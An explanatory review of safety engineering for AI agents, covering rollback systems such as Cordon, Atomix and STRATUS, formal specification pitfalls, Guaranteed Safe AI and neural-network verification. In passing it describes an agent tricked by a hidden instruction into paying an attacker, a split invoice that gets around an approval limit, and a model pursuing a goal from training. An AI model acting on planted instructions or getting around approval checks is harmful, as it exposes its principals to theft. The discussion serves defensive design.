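The developers tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all 45, and checks modelled on existing defences prevented it in 14. Cordon prevented it in all 45, but its developers built the workflows around the kinds of risk it was designed to catch, so other attacks may get past it. On two sets of ordinary tasks, an agent using Cordon completed about as many as the unprotected agent.

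Cordon's rollback tests show that version control alone can fail to undo many changes. In all 15 trials, Cordon restored every file and the task could continue. Git's ordinary reset left a median of 73 differences, mostly because it ignores untracked files, and no task could continue. Deleting the untracked files as well let 12 of the 15 tasks continue. The other three failed because Git hadn't restored the files' permissions.

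Holding effects back also gives people time to find what the automatic check missed. If the company releases payments at 5 p.m. and the finance staff compare them with the approved list at 4 p.m., they can cancel the £4,200 payment. They can also delete an email containing the company's bank details while it is still in the outbox, but once it is sent, the recipient has the details and may have copied them. Some messages can't be delayed, though. If an invoice lacks an order number, the assistant has to email the supplier and get a reply before it finishes the task.

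### When an outside service takes part

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats effects differently depending on whether they can be undone and whether they can be delayed. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, and holds the email. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the hotel and car and discards the email. This differs from a database rollback because the hotel still received the reservation and may charge a fee.

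The researchers tested several methods on 500 workflows that failed or had to be abandoned, where the agent should not have sent its email.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating after a failure | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly classified | 300 |

Two older methods that also hold the email back scored zero when programmers had set them up for the email tool. So the delay prevents the wrong emails, and Atomix's advantage is that it needs less code for each tool. The last row is a concern because the classifications are part of Atomix's trusted base, and Sufi's review shows how easily they can change.

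Holding effects back no longer helps once a task needs two irreversible ones. Suppose the assistant must pay a supplier and email it to say the money is on its way. Whichever it does first, the other may then fail. Databases can avoid this with two-phase commit, in which every participant must guarantee that it can finish before any is told to do so. Mohammadi and colleagues note that ordinary web services and email servers don't offer such a protocol, and that software built on top of the tools can't supply it. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects took place.

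If a payment goes through but the bank's reply is lost, a retry can pay twice, so payment services often reject a second request with the same identifying number. But *ACRFence* (2026) found that agents restored from a checkpoint write different tool calls the second time, which gets past these checks. For example, if the number is computed from the model's text, it will change when the model writes "INV-204" on one attempt and "Invoice 204" on the next. The harness can prevent this by creating the number itself and saving it before the first attempt.

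### STRATUS and its no-regression property

Engineers repair faults in cloud services by restarting programs, moving work between machines or changing settings. STRATUS, a group of language-model agents (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), tries to do this without human help. Its developers present a theorem that its repairs don't leave the system worse off, a property they call transactional no-regression.

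They measure how bad a state s is by its severity:

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

Here A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service agreements, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights are positive. A total outage has infinite severity. STRATUS records the state, runs a sequence of at most 20 commands, and measures again. It commits if severity hasn't risen, and otherwise undoes the commands in reverse order. If severity was b when STRATUS first detected the fault, the property is

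μ(s) ≤ b for every state s visible outside a transaction.

The proof is by induction. Severity starts at b, reading data doesn't change it, a committed transaction can't raise it, and an aborted one returns it to its earlier value. The developers state three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- Undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- Each transaction has a maximum number of commands. The proof doesn't need this, but it limits how long a repair can stay half finished.

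"Visible" here means visible to the other agents. In one of the developers' examples, a bad repair raises severity from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo returns it to 15. The property holds throughout, although customers would have had worse service until the undo. The proof also assumes that only agents change the system. If a disk fails during the repair, severity can rise above b even if STRATUS works as designed.

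Exact undo is the hardest assumption to meet. STRATUS blocks actions it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. Its developers acknowledge that exact undo remains difficult when a repair affects an application's own data or outside services.

In tests, STRATUS ran on GPT-4o and attempted repair problems from two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. The reference agents in the table came with the benchmarks and used the same model.

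| System | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS, one attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| STRATUS, retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, retries with undo | 69.2% | 50.0% |

On AIOpsLab, undo raised the number of problems solved from three to nine, probably because without it each failed repair made the next one harder. Undo made no difference on ITBench, where restarting the affected programs solved eight problems. Restarting worked because it cleared ITBench's simulated faults, but it usually wouldn't clear a real misconfiguration. STRATUS also cost about four times as much per AIOpsLab problem as the reference agent. These are small tests with a 2024 model, and *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, says the evidence for rollback and similar practices still comes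 mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

### Rollback needs a correct fault detector

A rollback system does nothing about a fault it doesn't detect. In one AIOpsLab problem, every program appeared to be running normally while 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS detected the fault because it also sends its own requests. According to *Incident-Arena* (2026), AIOpsLab counts a repair as successful if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench counts it as successful if the alert clears. By the first standard, a repair could pass while nearly every user request failed.

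The theft from the company would be even harder to detect this way, because the bank reports a successful payment, no program crashes, and the severity formula gives zero. STRATUS's theorem would hold for this system but wouldn't protect the company from the theft.

A false alarm can cause a correct action to be undone. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes a controller that reverses an agent's change if the service gets worse in the next few seconds, without diagnosing the cause. A surge of customers just after a good repair could make the controller undo it, and the controller would miss damage that takes an hour to appear. In a payment system, a false alarm could cancel a payment that the company owes.

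A language model can be used to look for faults that no fixed rule describes. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) restates the guarantees of database transactions for agents. Its system repeats a step if the step produces an error, if a model's review finds a problem, or if the model's confidence suggests weak evidence. The system did better than existing agents on data-analysis tasks. But a model can be confident and wrong, so passing these checks doesn't guarantee a correct result.

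### When repeated repair does damage

Retrying a repair is riskier than retrying a proof, because the check on a repair can be wrong. Suppose 15% of attempted repairs work, which is about the rate for STRATUS's single attempts on AIOpsLab. If the check passes all of those and 5% of the failures, then out of 1,000 attempts it will pass 150 good repairs and about 43 bad ones. An agent that retries until the check passes will therefore end with a bad repair about 22% of the time.

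Each attempt can also do harm that the check doesn't measure, such as interrupting customers or losing unsaved work. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of causing such harm, ten attempts have about an 18% chance of causing it at least once. STRATUS allows up to nine retries, and undoing each failed attempt helps only with reversible damage.

Limiting the number of changes an agent can make reduces this risk. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that maintain cloud services, counts every call that changes the system as a risk and limits how many such calls the agent can make. The agent must also report an incident before it can use certain restricted tools. The company could apply a similar rule to its assistant by allowing one automatic correction to a payment, then freezing the outbox until a person has looked at it. This would delay payments to some honest suppliers,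 but the company can apologise for a delay more easily than it can recover stolen money.

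## Writing the specification

Before a harness can enforce a limit of one automatic correction per payment, somebody has to write the limit as a precise rule and decide, for example, whether cancelling a payment and sending it again counts as one correction or two. A verifier can't help with this, because it only checks whether a program follows the rule it is given. If the rule is bad, a valid proof that the program follows it gives false assurance.

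### Four ways to prove the wrong thing

The rule may be wrong. Suppose the finance director wants an approval before every payment, and a programmer writes G(pay → F approve). F means "eventually", so a harness that pays on Monday and collects the approval on Friday satisfies the formula. The correct formula, G(pay → O approve), differs by one letter. O means "once" and refers to the past, so the approval can't come after the payment.

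An incomplete rule leaves out a case. If payments of £5,000 or more need approval, an assistant can pay a £9,800 invoice in two payments of £4,900 without asking anyone.

A rule is empty if it restricts nothing. Suppose the harness records each payment as "pay", but the rule is G(transfer → O approve). The harness never records a transfer, so the rule holds whatever payments the assistant makes.

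Finally, the rule may be correct but rest on false assumptions about the environment. A proof that payments go only to listed accounts might assume that only finance staff can edit the list. If the company later lets suppliers update their bank details on a web page, and copies the changes into the list overnight, anyone who steals a supplier's password can redirect its payments. The proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to the company's system because its assumption is false.

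The verifier returns "yes" in all four cases. Dantas and colleagues conclude that the specification's quality limits the process more than the verifier's power does.

### From a possible harm to a rule

Cases missing from a specification are hard to notice because nobody thought of them. Doshi and colleagues propose searching for them with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation safety. Engineers use it to look for harm that arises when parts interact, even if each part works as intended. This suits agents because their tools are often harmless when used separately.

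The table follows their calendar assistant from harm to rule, with the invoice assistant alongside for comparison.

| Step | Calendar assistant | Invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| List the people affected | The user and everyone invited to an event | The company and its suppliers |
| Ask what they value | The user values privacy | A supplier values prompt payment |
| Turn the value into a loss | Someone learns private information | The supplier's money goes to a thief |
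| Find behaviour that could cause the loss | An email about a changed meeting includes private details | The assistant pays an account number taken from an email |
| Write a requirement | Emails leave out private information unless the user authorises it | The assistant pays only accounts the supplier has confirmed |
| Write a rule about tool calls | No email may contain data that is private to its recipient | A payment may run only if its account number comes from the approved list |

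Before writing requirements, the developers decide which losses matter enough to address. The harness can block a call, refer it to a person, or require a further call, such as one that emails every attendee after the assistant moves a meeting.

The last step can lose part of the requirement. In the calendar example, the requirement forbids emails that reveal a personal reason for a change. The rule keeps an event's details only from people who aren't attending, so if the user types the reason into the meeting's description, the rule lets the assistant email it to every attendee.

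The method is still a proposal and has not been fully evaluated. Doshi and colleagues built a small model of the calendar assistant in Alloy, a tool that checks every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found leaks in the model without the rules but none once the rules were added, and the assistant could still move an event and tell the participants. They left for later work a working enforcement program and tests on a wider range of real tools.

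*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes later work by three of the same researchers on an assistant for medical records. GPT-5.2 drafted a safety policy, and hazard analysis expanded it to 88 rules. The researchers then wrote code by hand to enforce 23 of the rules, but not the other 65. With that code running, the assistant never broke those 23 rules. Without it, but with the same kind of structured tools, the assistant broke at least one of them in 23% of ordinary sessions and 62% of hostile ones.

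### Translating ordinary language into logic

Language models can write rules much faster than people. In *ActPlane* (2026), a GPT-5.5 agent translated 607 written policies for agents into a formal rule language. All 607 compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. Each policy cost about 3 cents to translate, compared with an estimated $11 per rule for a programmer. But compiling shows only that a rule is well formed, not that it expresses the intended policy. For example, G(pay → F approve) is well formed, but it lets an agent pay before the payment is approved.

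The results look much worse when translations are judged on meaning. Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one benchmark were semantically correct. Both figures come from *Planetarium*, by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, which first appeared in July 2024 and didn't test safety rules.

The models in that study translated puzzle descriptions into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which planning software uses to search for solutions. The puzzles involved stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. GPT-4o translated 24.8% correctly without worked examples. Gemma 2 27B, a model anyone can download, scored 34.2% after extra training on the task. These are two models' results on toy problems, so they don't give a general range for how often language models mistranslate rules.

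The study's method of checking meaning is more useful than its percentages. Many PDDL texts can describe the same puzzle, so Zuo and colleagues turned each one into a graph of objects and facts. They added every fact that the goal implied, then tested whether the model's graph matched the correct one. Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a solvable puzzle. About 70% described a solvable puzzle other than the one in the text, and a check for solvability alone would have accepted those answers.

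Many of the errors occurred because the models declared types for objects, such as "block" or "room", although two of the three puzzle definitions they received didn't use types. Scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) found a similar problem in temporal logic. In its test, which required each formula to use names from a supplied context, GPT-4o's formulas had the right meaning 8.3% of the time without examples and 14.7% with five. The most common fault was a name that didn't match the context, the same mistake that made the rule about transfers empty. These figures come from the developers of a competing translator. GPT-4o was also two years old by then, so current models would probably score higher. Still, Dantas and colleagues found no study with an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

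Work with newer models has mostly measured other things. Mondl and colleagues, of the company Sondera, had Gemini 3 Pro translate the 88-rule medical policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. They then replayed recorded sessions against the rules, which would have blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary-task sessions in which the agent tried to change a record.

Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence of broad coverage, but a single rule against all changes would have blocked all 259. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate which patient it meant and to get confirmation before a change. If the recordings contain no confirmations, as in AgentDojo, these rules forbid every change. They didn't measure whether the agent could still do its work, so their results don't show that the rules match the policy's meaning.

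Even with a correct formula for comparison, it is hard to check automatically whether a translation has the same meaning. One formula may use "pay" where the other uses "send_money", and a program can't tell whether they are equivalent until someone specifies which names correspond. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) therefore uses a language model as the judge, but the judge may make the same mistake about a requirement as the translator.

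A safer approach is to give the model less freedom. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) describes translators that choose from a set of known patterns and fill in the blanks. For the invoice rule, the pattern would be "no A before B", and the model would pick A and B from the harness's list of events. It could still choose the wrong pattern or the wrong event, but it couldn't invent a transfer that isn't on the list.

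### Checking the rule itself

The person who knows what the company wants often can't read logic. Ordinary code can translate a formula back into English using fixed templates, as *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) does when it builds test data. The faulty payment rule would become "always, if a payment happens, an approval eventually happens", and the finance director could object to "eventually". A language model is less suitable because it might write what the director expects instead of what the formula means.

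Engineers can also test a rule by breaking the program on purpose. If they delete the approval check from the harness and the proof still succeeds, the rule doesn't require approval. Google DeepMind's test with two old Signal bugs worked the same way. This method finds rules too weak to exclude a known fault, but it won't reveal the problem with split invoices unless someone thinks to build a harness that splits them.

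Another test looks for rules that are trivially true. For G(transfer → O approve), a model checker can search for a run that contains a transfer. If no run does, the rule restricts nothing. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) adds checks for contradictions, redundant rules, written requirements that no formal rule covers, and surprising conditions under which the policy allows an action.

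Two people or models can draft the same rule independently, and a tool can then look for a record that one version allows and the other forbids. For the O and F versions of the payment rule, a payment followed by an approval is such a record. The finance director can decide whether it should be legal without reading either formula. The check fails when both drafts contain the same mistake, as they did in the gift-card task in *FCP*. So a person still has to compare the final rules with the company's needs, and for a project like Signal that means reading thousands of lines.

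### How a PocketFlow rule became empty

Moon and Varshney put their PocketFlow specifications through three automatic checks:

- Dafny had to accept the text as well formed within 30 seconds.
- The software reduced the invariant to almost nothing and emptied the supporting lemmas, after which the proof had to fail.
- A language model put a plausible mistake into the proof file, after which the proof had to fail.

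One specification passed all three even though one of its safety rules restricted nothing. The rules came from a template with fixed fields, and the workflow that finds documents did things that no field covered. In a run where the model could see the workflow's code, the model left the nearest field blank. The rule applied to everything in that field, so leaving the field blank made the rule automatically true.

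The same thing would happen to the invoice assistant if the rule were "every entry in the list `payments` goes to an approved account" but the harness stored payments in a list called `transfers`. The list `payments` would stay empty, and any statement about all the members of an empty list is true, so the rule would hold even if the assistant paid an attacker.

The checks missed this because they damaged the invariant and the surrounding proof, which were sound, and didn't test whether each safety rule had anything to restrict. In the runs where the model couldn't see the code, it used one of the template's fields in place of the workflow's own data, and the rule still had something to restrict.

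Moon and Varshney also recommend checking that each rule's field is non-empty in some state the program can reach. This would have caught the error, but it would not catch a harness that records one kind of payment in `payments` and another kind elsewhere, because the list would be incomplete but not empty.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Rules about payments depend on a small part of the world, mainly the harness and the bank. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious programme called Guaranteed Safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

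These resemble the usual inputs to formal verification, but the environment could now include a power grid, a hospital or the people in it. t3n's *Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren* describes the aim as a "gatekeeper" AI that would use such models and proofs to keep other agents safe in areas like transport and energy. According to the article, gatekeepers were then purely hypothetical and formal verification worked only on fairly small systems.

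Andrew Dickson objected in an essay the same year that proofs apply to symbols, and any set of symbols describes the physical world only approximately. For example, nobody has a model of the human body accurate enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless. Even with a perfect model, measurements of the starting conditions would be incomplete.

This problem arises for the invoice assistant as soon as the company wants to pay only for goods that have arrived. The harness can check that the warehouse system contains a delivery scan, but a proof that the boxes contain paper would have to make assumptions about the driver, the clerk with the scanner and the supplier.

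Supporters reply that a guarantee doesn't need an exact model. The model can deliberately include more dangers than really exist, cover a single narrow use, or give probabilities instead of certainties. The first option leads to the false alarms that Seshia and colleagues expect for self-driving cars. The last has a simple limit. If a proof shows that harm has probability at most p when the model is right, and the model is wrong in some important way with probability q, then

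P(harm) ≤ p + q.

If p is one in a million and q is 1%, the bound is about 1%, and nearly all of it comes from doubts about the model. A better proof can reduce only p, so lowering the bound much further requires evidence about the world that reduces q.

Dickson's objection is therefore strong against guarantees about bodies, cities or economies, but much weaker against a rule such as "send no more than £10,000 a day", which concerns only messages that the harness itself writes.

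### What Safeguarded AI has delivered

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the original plan to build a shared language and platform for maintaining world models and specifications and checking proofs. ARIA also funded six teams from fields such as law, economics and philosophy to study how specifications could reflect what society values.

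Nine more teams were to develop safety guarantees for particular uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project was to use probabilistic models to check AI systems that run business processes, work similar to the invoice assistant's. Another was to produce safety specifications for software that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries.

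In November 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems that would use its tools. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that the money would do more good if spent on the tools themselves. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* sets out the new aim, an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce verified software and other verified products. ARIA expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Dalrymple has since become an adviser.

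By late 2026, the programme had produced theoretical groundwork, a set of tools and a revised plan, but it was far from producing a gatekeeper for a power grid. ARIA still describes turning the tools into "open, usable infrastructure" as work to be done, and a new round of ARIA funding closed to applications on 31 October. ARIA attributes the change of plan to the pace of AI progress, not to Dickson's argument. But the new focus favours areas where his objection has less force, since software and chip designs already have precise descriptions, unlike electricity customers.

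### What a record of actions can't settle

Better tools also won't help with a property that nobody can define. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and non-deception from their method, because these depend on what the model's words mean.

The record of the assistant's calls is enough to determine whether it paid an unlisted account, but not whether a payment did harm, because paying a genuine invoice and paying a false one can look identical there.

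Honesty is partly checkable. Suppose the assistant tells the manager, "I compared this invoice with the order." The record shows whether the assistant opened the order, so the harness can reject the claim if it didn't. The developers could make this check reliable by having the assistant tick a box to report the comparison, since a program can check a box more easily than a sentence. But the assistant could open the order and still mislead the manager by leaving out that the quantities differ. A rule against misleading people would have to define what the manager would reasonably conclude from the message, and there is no generally accepted definition of that.

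Intent is harder still. An assistant might pay an attacker because a hidden instruction fooled it, because it misread a number, or because its training gave it some goal that the payment served. Let r(x) be the record of run x, and let φ be any rule about records. Then

r(x) = r(y) ⇒ φ(r(x)) = φ(r(y)).

If two runs leave the same record, every rule that checks only the record gives them the same verdict, whatever happened inside the model. A more detailed record may distinguish some of these runs. Adding the model's written reasoning would be less reliable, because that reasoning can be inaccurate.

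A rule against paying unlisted accounts may be enough for the company, since it stops the payment in all three cases. The cause matters more when someone is deciding whether to give the assistant a new tool that the existing rules don't cover.

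## Proofs about the neural network

Two runs that leave the same record can differ only inside the model, so it would help to prove things about the model directly. This is possible in principle because a trained network's weights are fixed numbers, and its output is calculated from them by multiplication, addition and a few simple functions. But most of the networks for which such proofs succeed are far smaller than the ones that run agents, and the properties proved are much simpler than those a company would want.

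### Proving something for every input in a region

Most of this work asks one kind of question. Let N be the network, X a region of possible inputs and S a set of bad outputs. The verifier has to show that

N(x) ∉ S for every x ∈ X.

The most common version is local robustness. Suppose a network correctly labels a photo of a stop sign. X contains every image in which each pixel value is within ε of the photo's, and S contains every output that gives another label the highest score. A proof then shows that no change this small can alter the label. Researchers often write ε as a fraction such as 2/255, which means two steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

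Local robustness is easy to state because it compares the network's answer on an altered photo with its answer on the original, so nobody has to define what a stop sign looks like. A property such as "behaves safely" would need a formal definition of harm, which nobody has.

It also guarantees much less. A network that labels every image a stop sign is perfectly robust, just as a function that always returns 0 met the first bookkeeping requirement. The proof covers only images close to one photo, and a picture of the same sign with a sticker on it, or from a different angle, will usually fall outside that region.

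### Bounding a small network by hand

Many networks are built from units that multiply each input by a weight, add up the results, and then apply a function called ReLU. ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so each unit is either "on" and outputs its sum, or "off" and outputs 0.

Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two units that each compute ReLU(x). Its output is the first unit's value minus the second's. The output is always 0, but a verifier has to prove that without trying every x.

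The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest value of each unit separately. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This is sound but very loose, because it allows one unit to be 1 while the other is 0, which can't happen when both receive the same x. The method would fail to prove, for example, that the output stays below 0.1.

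Linear bounds fix this by describing each unit with a formula in x. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is x, so the output is x − x = 0. Many verifiers get the same effect with zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as lists of affine forms with common generators. This means each unit's value is a constant plus multiples of the same few unknowns. Here both units equal 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is between −1 and 1, so subtracting one from the other gives 0.

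Now let x range from −1 to 1. Each unit is off for part of the region and on for the rest, so no single straight line describes it. The verifier can enclose it between two lines instead:

x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ x/2 + 1/2.

The first unit is at most x/2 + 1/2 and the second at least x/2, so the output is at most 1/2. By the same argument it is at least −1/2.

To do better, the verifier splits the region at x = 0. Below 0, both units are off and the output is 0 − 0 = 0. Above 0, both are on and the output is x − x = 0.

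| Method | Output when x is from 0 to 1 | Output when x is from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Linear bounds and one split | 0 | 0 |

In branch and bound, the verifier picks a unit that could be on or off, treats the two possibilities as separate cases and recalculates the bounds in each. It keeps splitting any case it can't settle, and stops if it finds an actual input that breaks the property. With k undecided units there can be up to 2ᵏ cases, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. With good bounds, the verifier settles most cases long before it has split every unit, but this isn't guaranteed.

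*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) credits Guy Katz and colleagues with showing in 2017 that verifying such properties is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network could also be used to quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. One of these is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. One set of test problems, SAT ReLU, converts such puzzles into small ReLU networks that can produce a certain output exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

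NP-hardness describes the worst case, and four verifiers solved all 100 of these converted puzzles, which have up to 100 variables. On large networks, though, verification is usually incomplete, so a verifier may return "unknown" for a true property.

### The 2026 competition

Developers compare their verifiers every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Ten tools ran on a rented machine with 32 virtual processors and one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The other three ran on a machine with more processors and no graphics card.

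The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The second-place tool settled 92% and the third-place tool 79%. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool entered for comparison, settled 46%.

These totals depend heavily on which questions are included. Nearly a third of the questions concern tiny text classifiers from a benchmark called safeNLP. α,β-CROWN settled all of those and 91% of the rest. The table shows its results on six benchmarks.

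| Benchmark | Weights per network | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP, text classification | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, image classification | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
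| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ViT, image classification by transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 is about 1,800 times the size of the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every question about it and left 39% of the transformer questions open. Part of the reason is that some VGGNet16 questions let only a single pixel change. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observed in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that verifiers of local robustness were limited by either the number of neurons or the number of inputs allowed to vary. The comparison also exaggerates the gap, because the transformer benchmark excluded questions that a simpler verifier could already answer.

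*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller event with seven tools and 16 main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again. The questions changed so much between the two years that the overall totals don't measure how fast the field is improving.

Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, was written in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8, and had no incorrect results. That is encouraging, but the competition doesn't require tools to give a checkable proof when they claim a property is true. Nothing like Lean's kernel checks those claims, so the verifier itself is part of the trusted base. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

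Their figures show why that would help. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one result marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Agate had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. The published count doesn't separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples, although a false proof is much more dangerous to someone relying on the tool.

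A false proof can also go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while the next best tool proved 123. This could be a real advance, but the benchmark leaves out most questions with known counterexamples, and its creators warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also had ten incorrect results elsewhere. The benchmark SoundnessBench is designed to catch such errors with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss.

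### When the arithmetic rounds

Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so even a correct algorithm can prove something slightly different from what the network does. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. If a network's output is this sum and must not exceed 0.6, the network passes or fails depending on the order of addition. That order can differ between processors or between versions of the software that runs the network.

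This is the same kind of gap as the one in the bookkeeping function, whose proof assumed integers with no size limit. It caused a problem for the competition because earlier rules accepted counterexamples that fell outside the stated limits by up to a small tolerance. One tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct.

In 2026 a counterexample's input had to obey the limits exactly. The organisers ran the network on that input with one fixed version of the software. If the output missed violating the property by at most 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but the organisers didn't use its answer against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since borderline cases could still give different results on another machine.

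A verifier can keep its bounds valid by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which makes them slightly wider. It must also account for rounding in the network as the company runs it. PyRAT, the third-placed tool, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Many fast verifiers that run on graphics cards don't, so a proof with a very small margin is less reliable than one with a large margin.

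### Why transformers are harder

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which for text are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In a step called attention, each token gets a score s for every token it can draw on. A function called softmax turns K scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)).

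The token's new value is the average of the other tokens' values, using these weights.

A verifier can split a ReLU into two straight pieces and treat each exactly. Softmax is curved everywhere, so splitting tightens the bounds but never makes them exact. Softmax also makes each token's weight depend on every token's score, since raising one score lowers all the other weights. The attention scores are themselves hard to bound, because each comes from multiplying two vectors that may both vary.

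*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this problem exactly. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 4, and each token's e^s can be anywhere between 1 and 2. A verifier that bounds each weight separately uses the lowest possible weight, 1/(1 + 2 + 2) = 1/5, for all three tokens, so its lower bound on the weighted average is (0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 1. But the weights can't all be 1/5, because they have to add up to 1.

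The true minimum occurs when tokens with low values get as much weight as possible and tokens with high values get as little as possible. So the verifier can sort the tokens by value and only has to find where to switch from high scores to low.

| Tokens with e^s set to 2 | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| None | 5/3, or about 1.67 |
| The token worth 0 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| The tokens worth 0 and 1 | 6/5 = 1.20 |
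| All three | 10/6, or about 1.67 |

The minimum is 1.2, so the verifier can prove that the average never falls below 1.1, which it couldn't do with the cruder bound. With K tokens it has to check K + 1 combinations instead of 2ᴷ. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can get a tighter bound from the range of each score alone. Tightening it further requires other information, such as the fact that two scores can't both be high for the same input.

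The gains were large on easy tasks. For a small model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, with the image cut into 16 pieces and ε = 0.03, the share of correctly labelled images proved robust rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and a smaller ε of 0.02, it rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. The researchers also tested complete transformer blocks, in which ordinary layers follow the attention step, on pictures of clothing. The model labelled 70.8% of these test images correctly, and the method raised the share of all test images that were both labelled correctly and proved robust from 5.6% to 14.0%. The researchers calculated these figures with ordinary rounded arithmetic, but found no proof in the clothing test with a margin so small that rounding seemed likely to matter.

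These models each had one block and represented each token with 16 or 32 numbers. By a rough count, the larger block has 8,000 weights. Qwen3-32B, one of the models Kamath and colleagues ran in their customer-service tests, has about 32 billion, or four million times as many. It also has dozens of blocks, and looseness in the bounds from one block carries over into the next.

Longer inputs also take more computation to verify. Each attention calculation involves 256 pairwise scores for an input of 16 tokens, and up to 100 million for an agent's transcript of 10,000 tokens. A large model performs many such calculations in every block.

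### Text has no small changes

Local robustness makes sense for images because a pixel's brightness can change by a small amount, such as 2/255. Text has no equally small change, because an attacker who edits it replaces, adds or removes whole tokens. The number of possible edits grows very quickly with the number of tokens changed. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so replacing any three tokens in a 20-token sentence gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ alternatives.

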